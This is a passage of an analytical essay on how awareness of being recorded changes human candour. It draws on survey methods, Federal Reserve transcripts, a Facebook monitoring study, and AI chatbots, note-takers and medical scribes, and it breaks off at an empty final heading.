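An invented example shows why. Suppose that admitting to drug use would cause someone 10 units of harm through embarrassment, and that being exposed as a user and a liar would cause her 15. If she thinks the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected harm from lying is 1.5, so she lies. If she believes in a test that catches nine liars out of ten, the expected harm is 13.5, so she tells the truth. A higher chance of review makes it riskier to conceal something here, whereas it makes it riskier to speak in the cost-of-candour illustration. The New York police officers who filed more stop reports when they wore cameras may have reasoned in the same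 way as the drug user.

The evidence for the bogus pipeline is mixed. According to *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, it has generally failed to raise reports of drug use among adolescents, and a meta-analysis found no benefit for questions about alcohol and marijuana. A later experiment by Tourangeau and colleagues found that people admitted more, including illegal drug use. Among pregnant women who filled in a form themselves, those who believed a test would check their answers were nearly twice as likely to report drinking alcohol. The method might work only on people who believe in the test and have something to hide. It also depends on deceiving participants, which *Sources of Error* calls ethically questionable.

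Checking people's claims against a real record requires no deception. A tester who knows that a log shows whether she opened a file has little reason to falsely claim that she did. But the prospect of being checked can't make her report her preferences honestly, because no log shows what they are.

### Questions that protect each answer

Another approach is to ensure that no single answer reveals for certain what the person did. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 600 testers have ever approved an AI system's work without checking it. In a randomised response survey, each tester privately rolls a die. She must answer "yes" if she rolls a one, "no" if she rolls a six, and truthfully if she rolls any other number.

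Suppose that 30% of the testers say "yes". The die forces about one in six to do so, and four in six answer the real question. The true rate is therefore

(0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 0.20

About 20% of the testers have approved work without checking it, although the company doesn't know which ones.

The forced answers protect testers but add noise to the estimate. For a given number of testers, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 with a direct question and to (0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (4/6)² = 0.47 with the die, so the company needs about three times as many testers to get an equally precise estimate. The die can still be worthwhile. If half of the testers with something to hide would deny it when asked directly, the direct question would give an estimate of 10% instead of 20%, and a larger sample would narrow the margin of error around 10% without correcting the estimate.

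The protection is also incomplete. Of the 600 testers, 180 say "yes". On average, 100 of these have approved unchecked work, including some whom the die forced to say "yes". A manager who knows only that a tester said "yes" can raise his estimate of the chance that she did it from 20% to 56%. If she said "no", the estimate falls to about 5%.

Testers can sense this without doing the arithmetic. A tester who has always checked her work may dislike having to say "yes" because of a die roll, and so say "no" instead. If half of those who roll a one do this, the estimate falls from 20% to 7.5%. If all of them do, it falls to −5%, which is impossible. Yan lists such failures to follow the instructions, whether deliberate or mistaken, among the method's main drawbacks. She also cites studies in which the method increased reports of theft and of false tax returns.

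In six studies that could check each person's answer, randomised response was modestly more accurate on average, with 38% of answers wrong compared with 49% under other methods. Many people still concealed the truth, even though the roll of a die protected their answers.

In the crosswise model, people see two questions at once, such as whether they have ever cheated in an exam and whether they were born in October, November or December. They say only whether their answers are the same or different, so the method needs no die or forced answers. About a quarter of people were born in those months. If nobody had cheated, 75% would answer "same", and each percentage point of cheaters lowers that figure by half a point. If 65% answer "same", about 20% have cheated.

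No answer looks obviously innocent, so respondents aren't tempted to play safe. But people who misunderstand the instructions or click at random can inflate the estimate of cheating, so a higher estimate doesn't prove that respondents were more honest. If nobody has cheated and a tenth of respondents pick an answer at random, 72.5% will answer "same", and researchers will conclude that 5% have cheated.

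A list experiment is easier to understand. In Yan's example, one randomly chosen group is given a list of four activities, such as buying a new car or donating blood, and says how many they have done, but not which. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive item, getting a speeding ticket. If the first group averages 1.70 and the second 1.85, about 15% have had a ticket. Because people also differ in how many of the other activities they have done, the method can easily need more than twenty times as many respondents as a direct question.

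*Sensitivity Bias in Surveys* summarises an analysis by Graeme Blair and colleagues of thirty years of list experiments, mainly on political topics. The difference between protected and direct answers, which estimates how much people hide, was often under 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible. Blair and colleagues argue that people hide an answer when they fear that someone whose opinion they care about might learn of it and judge them. People usually care more what an employer who can read the log thinks of them than what an anonymous interviewer does, so surveys of the public may understate how much people hold back at work.

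All of these methods estimate how common something is in a group, and they work by hiding who did it. A company could learn from such a survey that 20% of its testers had approved unchecked work, but it would need testers who are willing to come forward to find out which approvals to check again.

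## Before-and-after studies of people who learned they were recorded

Participants in most disclosure experiments know that someone will keep their answers. Researchers would learn more by comparing what people say on the record with what the same people said when they expected no lasting record. The US Federal Reserve unintentionally made the kind of recording this comparison requires, one that the speakers did not expect to last.

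The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, consists of the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. From the mid-1970s, staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that nothing remained of the tapes afterwards, but staff typed up a nearly verbatim transcript before recording over each tape, and kept a copy in the archive.

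Most members learned of the archive in a conference call on 15 October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned a congressional committee that if members expected publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the rule to new meetings, which members had expected since late 1993.

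Staff transcribed the meetings both before and after October 1993. After that date, members knew that a transcript existed and expected the public to read it with their names attached. The episode therefore shows what happens when people's beliefs about a record change but the recording itself does not. It is an extreme case, because few employees expect outsiders to study everything they say in a meeting.

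### How to measure a meeting

Hansen and colleagues compared meetings from the four years before the discovery with meetings from the four years after it. They included only the 19 people who were members in autumn 1993, so that new appointments could not explain the results. They also analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members described the state of the economy, using material they had gathered over several weeks. In the second, they discussed what to do about interest rates. Greenspan opened the second part with his own proposal, and the others had to respond on the spot.

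Counting words, questions and numbers is easy. To measure what members talked about, Hansen and colleagues used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They set it to find 40 groups, which turned out to correspond to subjects such as inflation, trade and commodity prices. The model treats each speech as a mixture of topics:

P(v) = Σ (share of topic k in the speech) × (probability of word v in topic k), summed over all topics

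P(v) is the probability that any given word in the speech is the word v. For example, suppose a speech is 70% about inflation and 30% about trade, and "price" makes up 5% of the words about inflation and 1% of the words about trade. The expected share of "price" in the speech is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 3.8%. In practice, the program starts with the words and infers the topics from them.

To measure disagreement, Hansen and colleagues used the work of an economist, Meade, who had read the transcripts and recorded in 1,205 cases whether a member accepted Greenspan's proposal, wanted a lower rate or wanted a higher one. They identified which topics predicted her records and used those topics to estimate how likely each member was to have voiced no dissent. This method captures finer differences of opinion than a yes-or-no code, but because it infers disagreement from topics, a member who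 objected while discussing the usual ones could appear to agree.

### Longer speeches and fewer questions

The table shows how the average member's contribution to a meeting changed after October 1993, allowing for recessions, economic uncertainty and a few other differences between meetings.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +56.7 (+9.5%) | +92.1 (+29.9%) |
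| Separate statements | −0.52 (−10%) | −0.99 (−15.7%) |
| Questions | −0.04 (−2.5%) | −0.41 (−29.4%) |
| Numbers mentioned | +3.71 (+53.2%) | +1.86 (+44.6%) |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | Not estimated | −1.0 percentage point |

In the discussion of the economy, only the rise in numbers is significant at the 5% level. In the discussion of interest rates, every change except the one in dissent is significant.

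Members spoke at greater length but took fewer turns, as people do when they read out prepared statements. Hansen and colleagues cite a similar result from Woolley and Gardner (2017), who found fewer speakers per 100 words of transcript. Members' reasoning doesn't seem to have suffered. Publication had no independent effect on how often they gave reasons for their views, as measured by the words they used to introduce premises and conclusions.

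Greenspan was therefore right that the meetings would become more scripted, but these averages do not show that members stopped disagreeing. Meade and Stasavage (2008), who first used the episode as a natural experiment, did find that members became less likely to voice dissent from the chairman. They relied on Meade's reading of what members said, while Hansen and colleagues used the topics members discussed, and neither method is clearly better.

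The averages could also have changed for other reasons. After 1993 the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, and if editors removed brief interjections, the number of statements would fall even if members spoke as before. The economy was changing too. In 1993 the economist John Taylor also published work that may have made discussions of interest rates more technical at every central bank.

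### Newer members and veterans

Hansen and colleagues dealt with these problems by comparing members who sat in the same meeting. Career-concerns theory predicts that people with little track record will respond most to being observed, whereas a recession or a new editing policy should affect newcomers and veterans more or less alike. Their equation is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η × Eᵢₜ + φ × Dₜ × Eᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

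- yᵢₜ is what member i did in meeting t, such as the number of questions asked.
- αᵢ is that member's usual level, and δₜ captures anything that affected everyone in that meeting.
- Eᵢₜ is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve system, and η is the ordinary effect of one more year.
- Dₜ is 0 before the discovery and 1 after it.
- φ is the change in the effect of experience once members knew about the transcripts.
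- εᵢₜ is everything left over.

If φ is negative, newcomers increased the behaviour more than veterans did. Multiplying φ by 20 compares a newcomer with a colleague with 20 more years of experience.

| Measure | φ | Newcomer's change, compared with the veteran's |
|---|---|---|
| Economy: numbers mentioned | −0.21 | 4.2 more |
| Economy: share of speech on data topics | −0.00038 | 0.8 percentage points more |
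| Interest rates: statements | +0.082 | 1.6 fewer |
| Interest rates: questions | +0.026 | 0.5 fewer |
| Interest rates: numbers mentioned | −0.081 | 1.6 more |
| Interest rates: estimated chance of voicing no dissent | −0.0015 | 3 percentage points higher |

All six differences are statistically significant. When newcomers discussed the economy, they also covered subjects their colleagues had neglected, but they kept to a narrower range of subjects when they discussed interest rates. This fits the idea that the same person can be both careful and guarded. Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly for the part of the meeting they could prepare for, and to have held back where they might have to contradict the chairman.

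One sign of better preparation, newcomers' increased use of numbers when discussing the economy, may partly continue an older trend. To check whether newcomers and veterans were already drifting apart, Hansen and colleagues reran the analysis on earlier meetings as if the discovery had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of these numbers rose 47.5% relative to veterans' around this false date, compared with 48.1% around the real one, though the false-date result is too imprecise to be statistically significant. The other signs of preparation are less open to this doubt, because newcomers' use of data topics and their use of numbers when discussing interest rates both moved in the opposite direction around the false date.

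A member can also quote more numbers without knowing more. If she wants to look well informed to future readers, she can have a few statistics added to her script, much as a police officer can say 25 polite words to earn a better rating.

The evidence on dissent is weaker still. The difference of 3 percentage points is small, given that the estimated chance of voicing no dissent was already about 86%. It also stops being significant when the program sorts the words into 70 topics instead of 40, although its size hardly changes. When Hansen and colleagues ran the same equation on Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded record of dissent, the difference between newcomers and veterans pointed the same way but was not significant. The equation also measures only how newcomers changed relative to veterans. Since average dissent did not clearly change, newcomers may have dissented less, veterans may have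 dissented more, or both.

The drop in turns and questions is better evidence that newcomers held back. They had some reason to be cautious around the others in the room even when they thought nobody would ever read their words. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis bank, said in a book published in 1987 that a young president with "a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately. Once newcomers knew about the transcripts, they also had to consider readers outside the room.

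### Did newcomers gain influence?

Members' remarks should become more informative if they prepare more and less informative if they hold back. To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues calculated an influence score similar to PageRank, which ranks web pages by how many highly ranked pages link to them. A member scores higher when colleagues later discuss the subjects she raised, especially if those colleagues are influential themselves.

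Compared with veterans, newcomers gained influence over the committee, by 1.8% to 6.7% within a single meeting, depending on how one measures the similarity of two speeches, and by 0.8% to 5.5% from one meeting to the next. Their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity, though they don't claim that interest-rate policy improved.

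However, a member who conforms can also earn a high score. If the committee tends to return to the same subjects, a member who talks about what everyone else is discussing today will seem to have predicted what they discuss at the next meeting. The scores from one meeting to the next are based on the discussion of interest rates, where newcomers did start to sound more like their colleagues by one of the three similarity measures.

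The scores within a single meeting are less open to this objection. They compare what a member said about the economy with what colleagues later said about interest rates, and newcomers had become less like their colleagues in discussing the economy. These scores also rose, which is better evidence that newcomers contributed more. But the rise in influence on Greenspan within a meeting was not significant at the 5% level on any measure.

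### Disagreement outside the meeting

A transcript of a central bank meeting shows only what members said while they were being recorded. Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020), in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, argue that governors negotiate embarrassing disagreements before the meeting so that the public record looks harmonious. If so, publication has hidden their disagreements without reducing them.

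Their main evidence is the formal votes. Federal Reserve governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of those came after 1993. Their rate fell from about 5.5 dissents a year to one every five years, while the rate for presidents of the regional banks fell from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. Governors work in the same buildings as the chairman and can easily talk to him in private, while most of the presidents live in other cities. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in the 1990s, recalled that the chairman would visit each governor in the week before a meeting and explain which way he was leaning.

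Hansen and colleagues accept that such conversations took place but doubt that they explain the results. The committee broadly follows a law meant to stop federal bodies from settling business privately, which discourages the whole group from meeting in advance. Their main results also became stronger when they dropped every governor except Greenspan from the analysis.

This answers only part of the objection. It rules out private talks with governors as the cause of the differences between newcomers and veterans. But governors as a group may still have moved their arguments elsewhere, and the analysis would not detect that because it leaves out any change that affected both groups equally.

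The votes are also inconclusive. Members' votes were already public before 1993, so the transcripts did not reveal them. Governors might have stopped dissenting because Greenspan had become more dominant, or because they agreed with him more often.

Calomiris and Mamaysky also cite Cannon's (2015) work on the tone of members' language. After 1993, members made fewer but longer comments, and governors changed more than presidents. Presidents' tone predicted the state of the economy well in advance both before and after 1993. Governors' tone had moved with the economy, but after 1993 the relationship reversed. Calomiris and Mamaysky take this to mean that governors deliberately made their remarks less informative. The pattern would also appear if governors had their real discussion beforehand and treated the meeting as a formality.

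A company that records its safety meetings might find fewer objections in the transcripts and be unable to tell whether its engineers have stopped objecting or now object outside the meetings. The company can still act on an objection raised elsewhere if it reaches whoever makes the decision, but colleagues who didn't hear it can't answer it or learn from it.

The Bank of England found a compromise for its interest-rate committee, which meets for two days. Members argue freely on the first day and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after the meeting, so the public can't see how members changed their minds during the debate. If Hansen and colleagues are right, this gives members a reason to prepare good arguments without discouraging them from raising ideas they are unsure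 of on the first day.

### Facebook users who joined a study

In *Observer Effect in Social Media Use*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues examined how people posted on Facebook after agreeing to let researchers collect their posts. The paper, published at the 2024 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, covers just over 300 people, with an average of 82 months of posts from before they joined the study and 5 months from afterwards.

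The more detailed figures here come from a preprint by Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023). The participants were American office workers enrolled in a larger study of wellbeing at work, for which they also answered questionnaires and received sensors. The researchers asked them to keep using Facebook as usual.

Everyone in the study knew about the monitoring, so there was no unmonitored group to compare them with. The researchers instead used each group's earlier posts, allowing for trends and seasons, to forecast how much its members would have posted if they had never joined. They calculated the observer effect as the actual number of posts minus the forecast.

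Individuals post too irregularly for good forecasts, so the researchers sorted people into five groups by personality, cognitive ability, mood and sleep.

| Most marked traits of the group | Posts in the first two weeks | Posts over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious, less open to new experiences | 44% below forecast | Moved back towards forecast |
| High cognitive ability, emotionally stable | 26% below forecast | Moved back towards forecast |
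| Anxious, withdrawn | 36% above forecast | 17% above forecast |
| Outgoing, agreeable, emotionally stable | 70% above forecast | 24% above forecast |
| Very open to new experiences | No clear change | Above forecast |

The simple average of the four changes in the first two weeks is a 9% rise. Reporting only that figure would hide that two groups posted less than usual and another posted far more.

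To check whether such gaps were common before people joined, the researchers repeated the analysis for 150 random earlier dates. One group showed a significant change on two of these dates, another on one, and the other three groups on none. The gaps after joining are therefore unlikely to be ordinary fluctuations. But this check can't rule out a cause specific to 2018, when people joined the study. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke that March and may have changed how some participants used Facebook.

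### More posts, less about oneself

Most groups used words such as "I" and "my" less often after joining. The anxious, withdrawn group posted more than forecast but wrote less about family, friends and home, and used fewer emotional words. These people seem to have become more guarded about their own lives, which counting posts alone would not show. The outgoing group used more positive words and swore less, as people do when they want to make a good impression. It also wrote less about work, possibly because the researchers had recruited people through their employers.

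Other groups fit this pattern less well. The group that was very open to new experiences swore more and expressed more anger. The emotionally stable group with high cognitive ability kept much the same style but wrote more about family and friends. With 43 word categories and five groups, there are 215 possible comparisons, and about eleven would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The general decline in self-reference therefore deserves more trust than any single shift in vocabulary.

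The psychological explanations are also too flexible. Saha and colleagues use "self-monitoring", the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to an audience, to explain both why the conscientious group went silent and why the anxious and outgoing groups posted more. Because self-monitoring can explain either change, it doesn't predict which one will occur. The researchers acknowledge that their links to personality are hypotheses for later studies to test.

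The participants had also volunteered, and were given money or a chance to win some. People who strongly dislike being watched would probably have refused to hand over nearly seven years of posts. The study may therefore understate how much monitoring would change the behaviour of employees who can't refuse it.

### Do people get used to being recorded?

On Facebook, the change in how much people posted shrank after the first two weeks in four of the five groups, but did not disappear. The two groups that had posted less than forecast moved back towards their forecasts. The two that had posted more did too, and by more than the table suggests, because the 100-day figures include the first two weeks. If the forecast was the same for every day, the outgoing group went from 70% above it in the first two weeks to about 17% above it in the remaining 86 days, and the anxious group went from 36%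 to about 14%. The effect grew in the fifth group, whose members were very open to new experiences. They showed no clear change at first, but posted more than forecast over the 100 days.

A return to the normal posting rate doesn't prove that people were candid again, since they could still be avoiding personal subjects. The preprint reports changes in language for the whole time after joining as a single period, so its results can't show whether people went back to writing about themselves.

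There is less evidence that the effects faded at the Federal Reserve. When Hansen and colleagues cut a year from each end of their eight-year period, the differences between newcomers and veterans stayed about the same. If the effects had worn off quickly, leaving out the last year should have made them look larger. Governors also dissented only four times in the two decades after 1993, although the transcripts may not be the reason.

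One likely explanation for the difference is what each group learned from experience. Facebook users who had agreed to share their posts heard nothing more about them, so after two weeks they had reason to think that nobody was reading closely, or at least that nothing would come of it. The committee members could not learn this, because the first transcript made under the new rule was not due for publication until late 1998, after the period that Hansen and colleagues studied. They had changed how they spoke because of future readers, and each new meeting added to what those readers would eventually see.

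Caution could also become routine on the committee. Once most members bring a prepared statement, a newcomer who improvises stands out, so the practice can continue even if everyone stops thinking about the transcripts. People posting alone on Facebook have no shared routine that would sustain the change.

In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) extends the concern to AI by imagining someone who confides in a chatbot late at night and later learns that her words could become training data. Like the committee members in 1993, she would be discovering a record that had existed all along. The Facebook results suggest that she might hold back for a few weeks and then mostly return to her old habits if nothing more happened, but she would have little reason to relax if her employer began quoting her chats in meetings.

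## Recorded chatbots, meetings and medical visits

Saha's late-night chatbot user is imaginary, but researchers have begun to study real cases in which AI tools record people's chats, meetings and medical visits. Most of these studies rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and only a few measure it directly.

### Shared chatbot accounts

People who share a chatbot account know that others can read their chats, because the account keeps a single history that is open to everyone who uses it, whether a sister, a colleague or a stranger who splits the bill. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared accounts, mostly for ChatGPT, and interviewed 36. The evidence is all self-reported, since the researchers did not examine anyone's chats.

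Some interviewees censored themselves before they typed. One wrote in more formal and polite language because the others could see the exact wording. Another wanted the chatbot to tell a fortune from a birth date, just for fun, but said, "I think about asking, then stop myself." Others asked what they wanted, then deleted the chat, or used a temporary chat that left nothing in the history. Some opened separate free accounts for private questions.

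These habits have different consequences. Someone who deletes a chat has still received an answer to a candid question, whereas someone who stops before typing gets none. The company may also keep the deleted chat for up to 30 days. The shared history looks the same in both cases, so it can't show how often people went without help.

A few people wrote to impress their co-users. One participant polished their English before asking the chatbot for conversation practice, in case a co-user read the chat. The same person deleted most chats and used a private account for personal matters, so the shared history showed little besides their good English.

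They were right to expect others to read their chats, since 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted opening other people's, often despite a rule against it. One mother read what her child had written after a scolding. Another participant asked the chatbot whether a girlfriend was at fault in a quarrel, and the girlfriend read the chat and objected. In the cost-of-candour illustration, both the chance of review and the harm from a damaging remark are high for these users, because the likely reader is someone they live or work with.

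Some people therefore preferred to share with strangers. One said that close friends made them "more self-conscious, almost shy". This fits Blair and colleagues' view that people hide answers from those whose opinion they care about. It also suggests an unknown reviewer at OpenAI may inhibit people less than a colleague who shares their password.

The interviews can't show how much of this restraint came from sharing an account. One account owner avoided personal worries and playful questions but said they would probably hold back even on a private account, so they don't count as guarded under the definition used here. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, social media and university communities, so the sample doesn't represent Korean users in general. Privacy made up 63% of the rules that respondents described, but that is a share of coded passages (57 of 91), not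 of users.

### A man who stored everything he said

In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) followed one person much more closely, the lead author, Tobias Weinberg. He has a speech impairment and talks by typing on his phone and showing people the screen. From November 2024 to May 2025, he typed his face-to-face conversations into an app that stored every word, to train a language model to suggest sentences in his style. The app collected 19,764 messages.

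Within two weeks he noticed that he was censoring himself. He swore less, avoided dark jokes and stopped gossiping with the doorman. He described this as an automatic reaction to knowing that the app stored his words. Once he went back to his previous notes app so that he could complain to a friend about a neighbour without leaving a record.

He sometimes held back a joke because he thought, "I don't want the LLM to learn this from me." He expected the model to repeat what he typed, perhaps in front of the wrong people, and the finished model did occasionally suggest private details at inappropriate moments. Older theories of observation leave out this motive. Fear of punishment explains little of his restraint, since he was running the study himself and no employer was reading the log.

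The model also learned from a tamer version of his speech, because a filter removed 269 messages as potentially offensive before training, about 1.4% of the total. Nobody can count the jokes and complaints he never typed. A company that trains a model on logged conversations likewise can't measure what people withheld, only what it filtered out.

This is one man's diary, and he was a researcher looking for such effects. The messages record his behaviour, but he had no comparable log from before the study, so the claim that he changed rests on his own impressions. The Facebook researchers, by contrast, could compare people with years of their earlier posts.

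### Confiding in chatbots despite the log

Other users tell chatbots a great deal while knowing that a company stores it. In early 2025, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Ten mainly used Replika. The interviewees were very open with their chatbots, and several were more willing to seek support from a chatbot than from people they knew. One said of her Replika, "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you".

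The users remained aware of the company behind the chatbot. Many took steps to keep personal information from the company, although they often felt they had little control over their data. One user talked about relationships and sex but withheld the "deep, deep secrets".

Chiu and Foote distinguish between horizontal privacy (from other people) and vertical privacy (from companies and governments). Earlier research found that people generally worry more about the horizontal kind. This could explain why chatbot users seem so guarded in one study and so open in another, since a shared account exposes them to people they know, while an ordinary log exposes them only to a company. The same tendency might also explain the gap that Tran and colleagues found between people's privacy worries and what they discussed with ChatGPT.

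But Chiu and Foote sought out people who had confided in a chatbot and added only a few who had not. Their interviews show that some people confide despite the log, but they can't show how common this is or what the same people would have said to a chatbot that stored nothing.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) measured the behaviour of ten computer science students as they used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising text. The researchers planted names, addresses and other sensitive details in the material and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for these details.

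One to four days later, the students did similar tasks, but a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing certain personal details. It highlighted each detail and offered to delete it, make it vaguer or replace it with a fake one. The students became more aware of privacy and did more to protect the information, both with the panel's tools and by hand.

The researchers recorded both sessions, so the introduction of recording does not explain why the students became more careful. A well-timed reminder seems to have mattered more than the record itself. However, the panel always came second, when the students had more practice and might have guessed what the study was about. It also made hiding details easy, so its effect might come from convenience as well as from the warning.

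The students also weren't risking any secrets of their own. Replacing a name is different from withholding an opinion, and it may help people be candid. For example, an employee who changes her manager's name before asking a chatbot about bullying can describe everything else as it happened.

### AI note-takers and speaking time

The best-known figures on recorded meetings come from Read AI, which sells an AI assistant that records meetings. The company analysed 159,870 meetings over 60 days with Rebecca Hinds, a researcher in organisational behaviour. The study measured behaviour, including how long people spoke. Managers spoke only about 3% more than employees who don't manage anyone, after adjusting for how many people in each group attended.

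Women also had more speaking time than their numbers would suggest, but accounts differ on how much. Stoller (2026), in *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares*, and Davis, in *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More*, both write that women spoke or participated about 9% more than men. Hinds herself, writing for Katie Couric Media's *The Hidden "Taxes" Women Pay at Work*, put the figure at roughly 9% more "relative to their typical representation". In a meeting where half the participants are women, women would have 54.5% of the speaking time by her account and about 52% by the other.

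The more serious problem is that the figures cover only meetings that Read AI recorded, with no matching set of unrecorded ones. Hinds acknowledges that she therefore can't say whether AI caused the pattern. A Read AI blog post nevertheless credits the presence of AI with "eliminating the lopsided conversations and self-censoring". Davis compares the result with other studies in which women spoke 25% less than men, but those studies covered different meetings. Companies that buy a tool for measuring who speaks may have had more balanced meetings to begin with.

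Even if the tool did cause people to share speaking time more equally, that would not show that they spoke more candidly. Someone can talk at length about a test schedule and still withhold an objection. Federal Reserve members spoke at greater length once they knew about the transcripts, but they asked fewer questions. In Read AI's own data, women turned off their cameras and muted themselves 19% more often than men, according to Davis, which makes it less clear that women took a fuller part.

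An independent experiment suggests that coaching may also make speaking time more even. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), an AI agent called Emily spoke to participants before a meeting. One participant then "tried to let other members speak more", and another set a goal of contributing. Speaking time became more even, though with only seven groups the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). The researchers call the balance of speaking time an "imperfect proxy" for inclusion. They didn't test recording, but Read AI's product also shows leaders who speaks and for how long, so any effect it has might come from this feedback rather than from fear or awareness of the transcript.

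### What employees say about recorded meetings

Interviews give a more mixed picture than Read AI's averages. For *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools*, Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann (2023) interviewed 50 American, Chinese and German employees about software that analyses recorded meetings. The employees saw ways it could both reduce and increase psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated. They also asked whether employees or managers would control the data, and whether anyone would use it to evaluate them or only to help them learn.

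These questions match the use limits in the cost-of-candour illustration. A transcript can protect an employee if her manager denies hearing a warning, but it can also harm her if the manager searches it for signs of disloyalty. The interviews covered what employees thought about the tools, not what they said in meetings.

*AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated meeting minutes in the car industry, asked people whether they would accept recording if the company deleted the audio after processing it and used it for nothing else. The 41 answers averaged 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). The most common objection concerned personal or confidential information, while four people felt uncomfortable about recording and four feared deliberate misuse. The answers can't show how many people would have agreed without the promise of deletion, or whether those who agreed would speak freely while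 being recorded.

Many employees don't know whether a note-taker is present. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* reports a survey of 500 American workers that the law firm Kolmogorov Law commissioned in July 2026. A third (33.4%) had attended meetings with an AI note-taker, and another 22.4% didn't know whether anyone had recorded them. Of the 167 who had attended such meetings, only 34.7% said someone always asked permission first, and 3.6% learned of the recording only afterwards.

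A law firm has an interest in such findings, but they suggest a problem for research. Employees who don't know about a note-taker can't respond to it, while those who are never sure whether one is present may hold back in every meeting. If so, recorded and unrecorded meetings would differ little even if recording had made the whole company more guarded.

### Two court cases

*When AI Joins the Meeting* (September 2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, cites two American lawsuits that show what can happen to people who forget about an AI note-taker or never agreed to it.

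On 3 February 2025 Marathon Engineering & Environmental Services dismissed a scientist, Lindsay Waninger, in a remote meeting with three colleagues. After she left the call, the others kept talking and Fireflies.ai, an AI meeting assistant, kept recording. It then gave her the transcript, in which one person hoped that a replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". Waninger sued in New Jersey on 12 August 2026, alleging that her work was satisfactory and that the company had dismissed her because of her gender.

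The speaker probably forgot about the note-taker or assumed it had left with her. The note-taker may have captured a candid remark because nobody expected a lasting record, as with the Federal Reserve's tapes before 1993. The remark could help Waninger prove her case, so the recording may have protected the person with less power in the meeting. People who hear about the case could treat job applicants more fairly, or they could check that the note-taker has left before discussing them.

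Joe Lazzarotti, an employment lawyer Stoller interviewed, increasingly advises companies after similar accidents, in which an AI note-taker kept running after people left, recorded gossip about absent colleagues and emailed it to the whole team.

The other case, *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, combines lawsuits filed in 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Otter.ai's assistant joined remote meetings, transcribed them and used the data to train its models without the consent that federal and Californian law requires. Otter.ai replied that it was only providing a service to the participants. The court disagreed and considered the company a third-party eavesdropper because it had collected, kept and used the conversations for its own commercial purposes. This seems to be a ruling on whether the claims can proceed, not a final judgment. Otter.ai denies the allegations, and KEYT describes the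 case as pending.

The court also held that plaintiffs who allege a confidential conversation must give factual details about its contents, not just call it "private" or "sensitive." They therefore have to reveal some of what they wanted to protect. The ruling is of little use to someone who noticed the assistant and kept quiet, since she has no intercepted words to describe.

Clifford Chance advises companies to restrict recording in sensitive discussions and to stop tools from sharing transcripts automatically. Some companies also give the host a "kill switch", according to Stoller. These measures could help people speak openly, but they also keep the most sensitive discussions out of the archive. A company that searches its transcripts for safety concerns could then find few, because staff followed the rules and didn't record those discussions. Records of central bankers' meetings may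 be incomplete in a similar way, if the bankers settled their disagreements beforehand.

### What patients say they would withhold

Patients often have more to hide than people in meetings, and a doctor may need to know what they are hiding. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who said they had experienced an AI scribe. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) surveyed patients in the waiting room of a British fracture clinic, 54 of whom answered the questions about scribes.

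| Study | Topic of conversation | Patients who expected to be less open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues | Mental health | 36 of 103 (35.0%) |
| Lawrence and colleagues | Sexual health | 42 of 103 (40.8%) |
| Lawrence and colleagues | Illicit activity | 53 of 103 (51.5%) |
| Kathiramalai and colleagues | Their concerns in general | 16 of 54 (29.6%) |

The New York patients worried most about discussing illicit activity, which makes sense because a record of it could have legal consequences. 77.7% wanted to know whether discussing it in a recorded visit carried legal risks. For a routine physical examination, 63.1% said that a scribe would not change their behaviour. In the fracture clinic, 44.4% of patients disagreed that they would be less open.

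All these figures are predictions, and people may act differently when they are in pain and want help. Only six of the British patients said they understood very well how such scribes work. The New York patients came from a paid research app, their average age was 37, and most had a university degree. They may therefore know more about data than other patients, or worry more about it.

Whether patients consent to a scribe seems to depend heavily on what clinics tell them. When Lawrence and colleagues described the scribe briefly, 81.6% of patients consented. When they added details about its AI features, data storage and the companies involved, only 55.3% did. Some patients who now speak freely in front of a scribe may do so because nobody has explained it to them, and they might be less open after a full explanation.

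### What happened in real visits

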